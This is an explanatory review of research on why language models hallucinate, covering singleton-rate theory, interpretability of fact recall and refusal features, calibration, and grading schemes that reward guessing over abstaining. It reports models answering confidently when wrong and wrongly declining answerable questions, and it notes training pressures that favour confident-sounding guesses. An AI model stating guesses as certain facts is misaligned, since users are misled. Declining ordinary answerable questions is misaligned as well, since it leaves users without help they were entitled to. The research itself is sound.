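Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on this relationship. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. The researchers set the singleton rate by repeating some training records more than others. As the rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

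The rise is only half as steep as the rise in the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theory, because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) small versions of two older neural language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons went with fewer false statements. They also deliberately made the models' calibration worse by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last phase of training, the smallest T5 model produced about 40% fewer false statements, and its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. This is what one would expect if good calibration is part of the cause of false statements.

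The method worked less well on GPT-2, which is closer in design to current assistants. Repetition late in training increased the false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

These experiments support the direction of the effect more strongly than the formula. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and data, so they used the bound as a guide and did not test it strictly. All their models are tiny by current standards, and the neural ones learned the biographies in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem behind the bound. Tests on a large base model by people with no connection to the theory would be stronger evidence.

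### Errors that missing facts don't explain

Country capitals all appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get them wrong. Few references to books and articles should be singletons either, because they appear on researchers' web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version of their paper. It is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum, so a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

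Their suggested explanation is a poor model, meaning one whose design or training doesn't suit the task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Consider two sentences:

- She lost it and was completely out of … her mind.
- He lost it and was completely out of … his mind.

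In both cases the model's only input is "out of", so it must treat them the same way. If the two cases are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Some modern models miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" for a similar reason. They receive the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gets around this by spelling the word out in its working text and then checking each letter. Kalai and colleagues take R1's success as a sign that the fault lay in the older model, since both models probably had similar training data.

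Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. The question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong, probably because they answer it like more common questions that look similar.

Errors in the training data are another cause. Base models reproduce misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training text, and post-training removes some of these. The paper offers no theorem for this, since it is hardly surprising that a model trained on falsehoods repeats some of them.

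Before the 2025 theorem, Sun, Xu and colleagues tested models on popular and obscure facts in *Head-to-Tail* (2023) and found that they did worse on the obscure ones. We would expect this from the singleton argument. Larger models have since stored many more facts, as the AA-Omniscience results show, but some facts are still too obscure for them.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In the theorem, a question and its reverse count as separate questions. The training text may answer one hundreds of times and never answer the other, and that repetition then doesn't protect the model from getting the other wrong. More recently, Calderon and colleagues have treated cases like the Oasis gig as failures of recall.

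### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be free of hallucination. In the paper's formal world, every question has exactly one correct output, and a model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives a different output to at least one question. The proof does not depend on any facts being rare.

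The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then construct a world in which the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

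The mathematics is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. The proof takes any model and uses the model's own answers to construct a possible world in which it errs. This does not establish whether, or how often, the model errs in the actual world on questions that people ask. Suppose the first question on the list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first forty questions and wrong on all the rest is wrong on infinitely many, yet fewer than one in a trillion of its answers will be false. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of argument, and its subtitle adds that innate inevitability cannot explain the problems of models in practice.

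*Innovation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between statistical results showing that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate and those showing that it hallucinates at about the rate of the missing facts. Only the second kind is relevant to how many wrong birthdays a user should expect.

A more basic objection is that a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build such a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system violates the calibration condition, so they hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Vempala said in a talk on their work that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

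Xu and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to a model that can use outside knowledge, such as a database. They maintain that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which is true, but users need a model that is right about the actual world.

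The database system is safe because it can check whether a question is in its table, but it is useless for nearly everything people ask. In other theoretical work, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. An assistant can give up some of that range by declining questions. To decline the right ones, it needs some internal signal that separates Einstein's birthday, which it has stored, from Kalai's, which it probably hasn't.

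## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact or invents one?

Researchers have found signals of this kind inside language models. Turning these signals up or down has made models decline questions about famous people and invent facts about unknown ones. But the best-understood signals track whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name without having the fact a user asks for. It can also have the fact stored and still give a wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from small models, so it may not apply well to the leading assistants.

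### From a name to a fact

Current assistants run on transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer a token has a long list of numbers, called its representation, and the layer adds to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the representation after layer l. aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

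A model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" should predict "Seattle". Only the name identifies the building, but the model makes its prediction at the word "of", so information about the building has to get from the name to "of". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for its route with a method called causal tracing. They ran a model on an intact sentence and saved all the representations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the name, which made the right answer much less likely. They repeated the noisy run with one saved representation put back and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For the Space Needle, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

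Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 representation at the name's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When the researchers also kept the MLP blocks in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. This suggested that MLP blocks at the end of the name retrieve what the model has stored about it.

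*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its name, which for the Space Needle might include towers, tourism and Seattle. Separately, the model carries information about the relation from the words "is in the city of" to the last token. Attention in later layers then extracts the attribute that fits the relation, in this case Seattle.

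Two results support this account. When the model extracted the right attribute, that attribute ranked first in the output of attention but only about 1,000th, on average, in the representation of the name. Attention was therefore selecting the attribute rather than just passing on whatever was most prominent. When the researchers replaced the enriched representation with one from an earlier layer, extraction succeeded up to 50% less often.

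Later work has changed some details. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in a larger model, GPT-J, but the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the end of the name, probably because they join its pieces together. The location of a fact is also less exact than "layer 15" suggests, because researchers tracing MLP blocks usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. In the Space Needle example they restored ten. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also reported differences between where tracing locates a fact and where changing the parameters succeeds in editing it. Tracing shows which parts of the network an answer passes through, which need not be where the fact is stored.

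This process can continue even when a fact is missing. If someone asks about an invented tower, the words "in the city of" still make city names likely, and the model still has to produce a next token. To decline, it needs something else that makes answering less likely.

### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a candidate in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of voice.

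The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active almost only on known subjects, including LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

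These features affect whether the model declines to answer. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, turning up the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. Removing that feature from the parameters made it decline far less often. The feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, even a famous one, so it interfered with the extraction step described above. The effects on refusals were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

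Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the assistant built from it. The model seems to learn to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and post-training then uses that distinction to control refusals.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball", as a base model would. In a conversation, it apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

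Anthropic's researchers approximated the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features and traced how these influenced one another. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default in conversations. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, instead of declining to answer. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical".

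This mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model answered that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too.

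Recognizing Karpathy's name was enough to weaken the model's tendency to decline, even though it could not recall any of his papers. The information it had stored about him made the invented answer plausible. A half-familiar name may therefore be riskier than an obscure one. The same process may explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, who has published widely on machine learning, but only a trace of that model could confirm this.

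Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. A default of declining also cannot be equally strong in every assistant. GPT-5.5 rarely declined a question on AA-Omniscience, so if it has such a default, something usually overrides it.

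### When the tendency to decline is too weak

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model comes to answer a question it should decline. They tested ten open assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer. Others came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents removed.

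Just before a model writes its first token, every possible token has a score. The researchers compared the best score among tokens that begin an answer with the best score among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately":

Δ = z(answer) − z(refusal)

A model tends to answer when Δ is zero or more and to decline when it is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

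To find which parts of a model determine Δ, the researchers put a dial on every MLP block and every attention head, one of the units that carry out attention. They set the dials to make Δ high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the dials open in one run and shut in another. The parts whose dials resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Parts that pushed the model toward answering tended to sit in earlier layers. Parts that pushed it toward declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier push.

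Turning up the parts of the models that favour declining, by up to three times, reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more reluctant to answer but not much better at telling which questions to decline. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, their share of right decisions would rise from 69.2% to 69.4%.

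Strengthening the parts that favour refusing a thousandfold had almost the same effect as strengthening them a hundredfold, and the models still answered many unanswerable questions. A transformer rescales its representations at every layer, so once one part dominates, making it larger changes little. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the strength of the parts that favour answering brought wrongful refusals close to zero.

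Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default unless recognition suppresses that response, while these ten models first build toward an answer and only late in the process correct toward declining. Both accounts may be right, since the studies used different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most errors in factual lookups.

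### Stored but not recalled

When a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, declining hides something that it could have told the user.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for such hidden knowledge. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the right one if it was missing.

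They then scored every candidate in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representation of a question and answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers had trained the probe on separate questions. For each method they calculated

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

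where a pair consists of one right and one wrong answer, and the method ranks it correctly by giving the right answer the higher score. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW".

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
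| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong candidates make eight right-wrong pairs. The generation probabilities rank three of them correctly, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so K is 1. Whether "BMW" is then a lie depends partly on whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

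Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities, which was to ask the model whether a given answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model gave the right answer in different words lowers this to 7.2%.

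Ranking answers is easier than producing them, just as a multiple-choice exam is easier than a fill-in-the-blank one. The probe gave even the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a score below 0.5, so a system that rejected every answer below that threshold would have rejected it too. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. Many of the right answers the probe could identify were therefore of no use in practice, because the models never generated them.

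The largest models appear to have this problem too. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and concluded that the leading ones had stored nearly all the facts in question. Yet these models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly. Failures of recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. The share depends on which facts the researchers chose and what they accepted as evidence that a fact was stored. If researchers count faint traces as storage, they will find few missing facts and many failures of recall.

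With thinking turned on, the share of facts that the leading models failed to recall fell to 11–12%, so thinking can bring out stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that thinking gave models access to answers that were otherwise practically out of reach, even for simple questions with nothing to work out.

Reasoning helps a model recall a fact partly because the model can first write down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. A model trying to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk club might list Manchester bands of the time and then reach Oasis. But if the model invents one of those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions and found that, by default,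 they don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Further reinforcement learning improved that reasoning.

### Confident errors on stored facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can give a wrong answer with high probability even when it can recall the correct fact. A system that declined to answer only when the probability of its answer was low would miss these errors.

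Researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again in two different settings. In one, the user wrote like a child who wanted help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob were taking a hard test on which a guess was better than no answer, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now got some of the questions wrong.

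The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was higher overall for right answers, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones still counted as confident.

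The researchers set out to provoke these errors, so those percentages do not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. But the confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With the base version of Mistral on one set of trivia questions, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both, compared with 5% for errors picked at random.

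Post-training made Mistral more confident in its errors. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues made only one comparison of model sizes, and found that Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

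### How well internal signals predict errors

Researchers often rate an error signal by how often it marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. This measure, called AUROC, is 100 for a perfect signal and 50 for a coin toss. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant that scored 73. The feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

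Nguyen and colleagues got higher scores on the easier task of telling answerable from unanswerable questions. Across their ten models, Δ averaged 78, and a small classifier trained on the parts of the circuit averaged 86. Semantic entropy averaged about 53 in the same comparison. It detects answers that vary, so it can miss an unsupported answer that a model gives every time.

The classifier made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, up from 69.2%. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions, which accounted for most of the improvement. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the published averages imply, the models would still have answered about 24.5% of those, down from 29.6%.

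Real users probably ask mostly answerable questions, which makes such a classifier look worse. If 10 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, then at the same rates an assistant would correctly decline 7 or 8 of them. It would also decline about 11 of the 90 it should answer, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have better signals. Within each family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model's Δ generally separated the two kinds of question better. Their method also worked on two bigger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and improved decisions on new sets of questions by 6.3 percentage points. But the features that Ferrando and colleagues found had weaker effects in the larger models they tried. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found were also no rarer in larger models.

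None of these models is comparable to the leading assistants, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on those assistants because their parameters are not public. Anthropic could examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model, but Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024. When an assistant thinks before it replies, a signal measured before the first token may be a poor guide to an answer that comes hundreds of tokens later, after the model has recalled some facts and perhaps invented others.

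Small models and leading models may also make different kinds of errors. In a small model, many wrong answers involve people and things it has stored little about, and a feature for unfamiliar names can catch some of those. If Calderon and colleagues are right, the leading models have stored most of the facts they get wrong. The names in those questions will usually be familiar, so the feature would not activate.

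## Why does a guess sound certain, and can that be trained out?

Most tests of language models give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that developers tune for high marks will therefore tend to guess and to word its guesses as definite answers. Prompts and further training can make a model decline to answer more often, and they cut errors sharply. So far, they also suppress many right answers and do little about errors made with high confidence.

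### Why guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random date for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The guess also has to be specific. Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but "sometime in autumn" would score zero on a test that requires a date, while "30 September" could earn the point.

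Kalai and colleagues put this in general form as Observation 1. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. The model doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, so it can only go by probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, an abstention never has the highest expected score. If there are n possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, then

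Pr(accepts answer 1) + … + Pr(accepts answer n) ≥ 1

At least one answer must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more, which beats the zero for abstaining.

The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument depends on how many real tests give no credit for "I don't know". In 2025 they examined ten influential tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but people often quote only its accuracy, contrary to its creators' intentions.

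Developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank higher on nearly every leaderboard than the one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and the company will probably release the model that guesses.

That last step is an inference. The survey shows what public tests reward, but companies don't publish the rewards they use in training. Several of the nine tests also have little to do with factual knowledge. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and SWE-bench checks whether a software patch works. Nobody has shown that learning to attempt every patch makes a model more likely to make up facts such as a person's birthday.

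There is more direct evidence for factual questions. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table gives the results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by one.

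| Model | Right, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. But accuracy fell in all four, so a company that chose between versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

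### Confidence after post-training

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Training then adjusts the assistant's parameters so that it produces replies the reward model rates more highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the assistant overconfident.

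Since a reward model learns from people's ratings, this bias suggests that the raters liked confident answers. The evidence is only indirect, because a reward model can also learn an accidental pattern, for instance if the better replies in its training examples happened to be more confident.

The GPT-4 measurements mentioned earlier, in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, date from 2023.

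Newer measurements often use the expected calibration error. Testers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model that had 90% confidence in every answer and got 60% right would have an error of 0.3. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports values above 0.3 for every model it tested on mathematics problems, mostly because of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then raised the models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence. A mistake in a calculation differs from a missing fact, so these values may not carry over to factual questions.

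The chat format also seems to affect how confident a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Some also shift their confidence to agree with what the user believes.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage helps somewhat. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reviews research from 2023 which found that the percentages stated by post-trained models are better calibrated than the probabilities those models assign to their answers. The stated percentages still tend to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

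Some loss of calibration is desirable, however. A base model that learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing unfamiliar birthdays becomes less calibrated by the measure in the pretraining theorem. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect good post-training to reduce both hallucination and this kind of calibration. But loss of calibration harms users when the model gives a wrong answer and assigns it a high probability.

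### Putting a price on errors

If the grader subtracts L points for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, that is, p > L / (1 + L)

To make t the break-even confidence, the grader should set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for the middle case, which is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The version in *Nature* has 3. The average score for answering then works out as follows, with abstention always scoring zero.

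| Threshold | Penalty | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and the net score in AA-Omniscience does the same with a penalty of L = 1. Kalai and colleagues propose that AI developers state the penalty in the question itself, with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. They also propose adding such instructions to the main tests that companies already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

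The case for stating the penalty for a wrong answer is that otherwise no single model can be best. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the size of the penalty decided whether Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 came out ahead. A model told how confident it must be to answer can adjust when it answers and when it declines. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

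They tried this with the same four models. At a penalty of 1, just telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The safeguard of comparing two answers now improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but still so rarely that answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

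The safeguard also improved scores at a penalty of zero, but for that test the researchers changed the procedure so that the model had to pick the better of its two answers and could not decline. A developer could make the same change on an ordinary accuracy test without stating any rules, so the result doesn't prove that stating the rules removes the conflict with accuracy. The experiment does show that the safeguard helps when errors are penalized, but a company still has to decide to penalize them.

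### Prompts that ask for caution

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this instruction with a longer prompt on PopQA, a test with many questions about little-known people and things. The longer prompt asks the model to state its confidence, specifies a payoff for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

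In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means when p is above 70%. The scoring is only described in the prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters. Each time the model abstained, the researchers then made it guess, to find out whether the answer it had withheld was right.

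The results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates, were:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
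| Llama 3 8B, question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

The short instruction made Llama decline almost every question and halved the number of questions GPT-5 mini answered correctly. The I-CALM prompt avoided both outcomes and removed more than 60% of these two models' wrong answers. The choice between the two prompts made almost no difference for Gemini.

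The longer prompt was not always the best choice either. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence and kept only the most confident 56% of its answers, 32.3% of those were wrong. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered the same share of questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. On average over the three models, though, I-CALM worked better for selecting which answers to withhold.

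With the payoffs removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. With the request for a confidence figure removed instead, it answered only 25%. The payoffs made the model cautious, and stating a confidence seems to have kept it from declining questions it could answer.

But GPT-5 mini was not calculating expected scores. In a test that seems to have left out the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, so that answering made sense only at a confidence above 99.4%. The share of given answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. The researchers also tried a reward of 40 for abstaining, more than any answer could earn. The model should then have declined every question, but it still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before. It abstains more when a prompt makes abstaining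 sound attractive, but the numbers in the prompt do not reliably set how confident it must be to answer.

### Training on the model's own doubt

Training can change the model's habits without a special prompt. The usual method requires a large set of questions with known answers and teaches the model to decline the ones it got wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether the probabilities the model assigns to its own words could replace the known answers.

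For each training question they let the model answer and averaged the logarithms of its token probabilities:

s = (1/m) × [log p(t₁) + … + log p(t_m)]

where t₁ to t_m are the tokens of the answer, each with its probability given the question and the tokens before it. For the questions with the lowest s, they replaced the model's answer with "I'm not sure." For the rest they kept the answer the model had given, right or wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on the result.

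They did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen3 families, and tested them on 700 trivia questions about people and things absent from the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B originally got 44.5% of its answers wrong. After training, it answered only 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those answers wrong. If the original model answered every question, as it was meant to, right answers fell from about 55 to 32 per 100 questions, and wrong ones from about 45 to 6. Qwen3-8B lost more right answers, falling from about 42 to 16 per 100.

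Training with known answers left Llama 3.1 8B with a 14.9% share of wrong answers, and the researchers detected no difference between the two methods in any of the six models. However, they trained each model only once, and a test of 700 questions could miss a small difference. As a control, they trained models harder on the answers to the low-probability questions without teaching them to decline. The error rate did not change, so the improvement came from declining to answer rather than from learning more facts.

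The weak point is that models assign a high probability to many of their wrong answers, as Simhi and colleagues had already found in other models. Asaria and colleagues report such confident errors on 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a looser setting in which the models declined far less, since no model in the comparison above answered more than about 7% of the questions wrongly. The strict setting caught more errors only by discarding right answers too. Training also uses the confident errors as examples for the model to follow.

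### Rewards for knowing when to answer

Reinforcement learning seems the natural place to apply the penalty, because the reward can include it directly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They put a threshold t in the prompt and gave the model a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Dividing these rewards by 1 − t gives the scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which are 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0.

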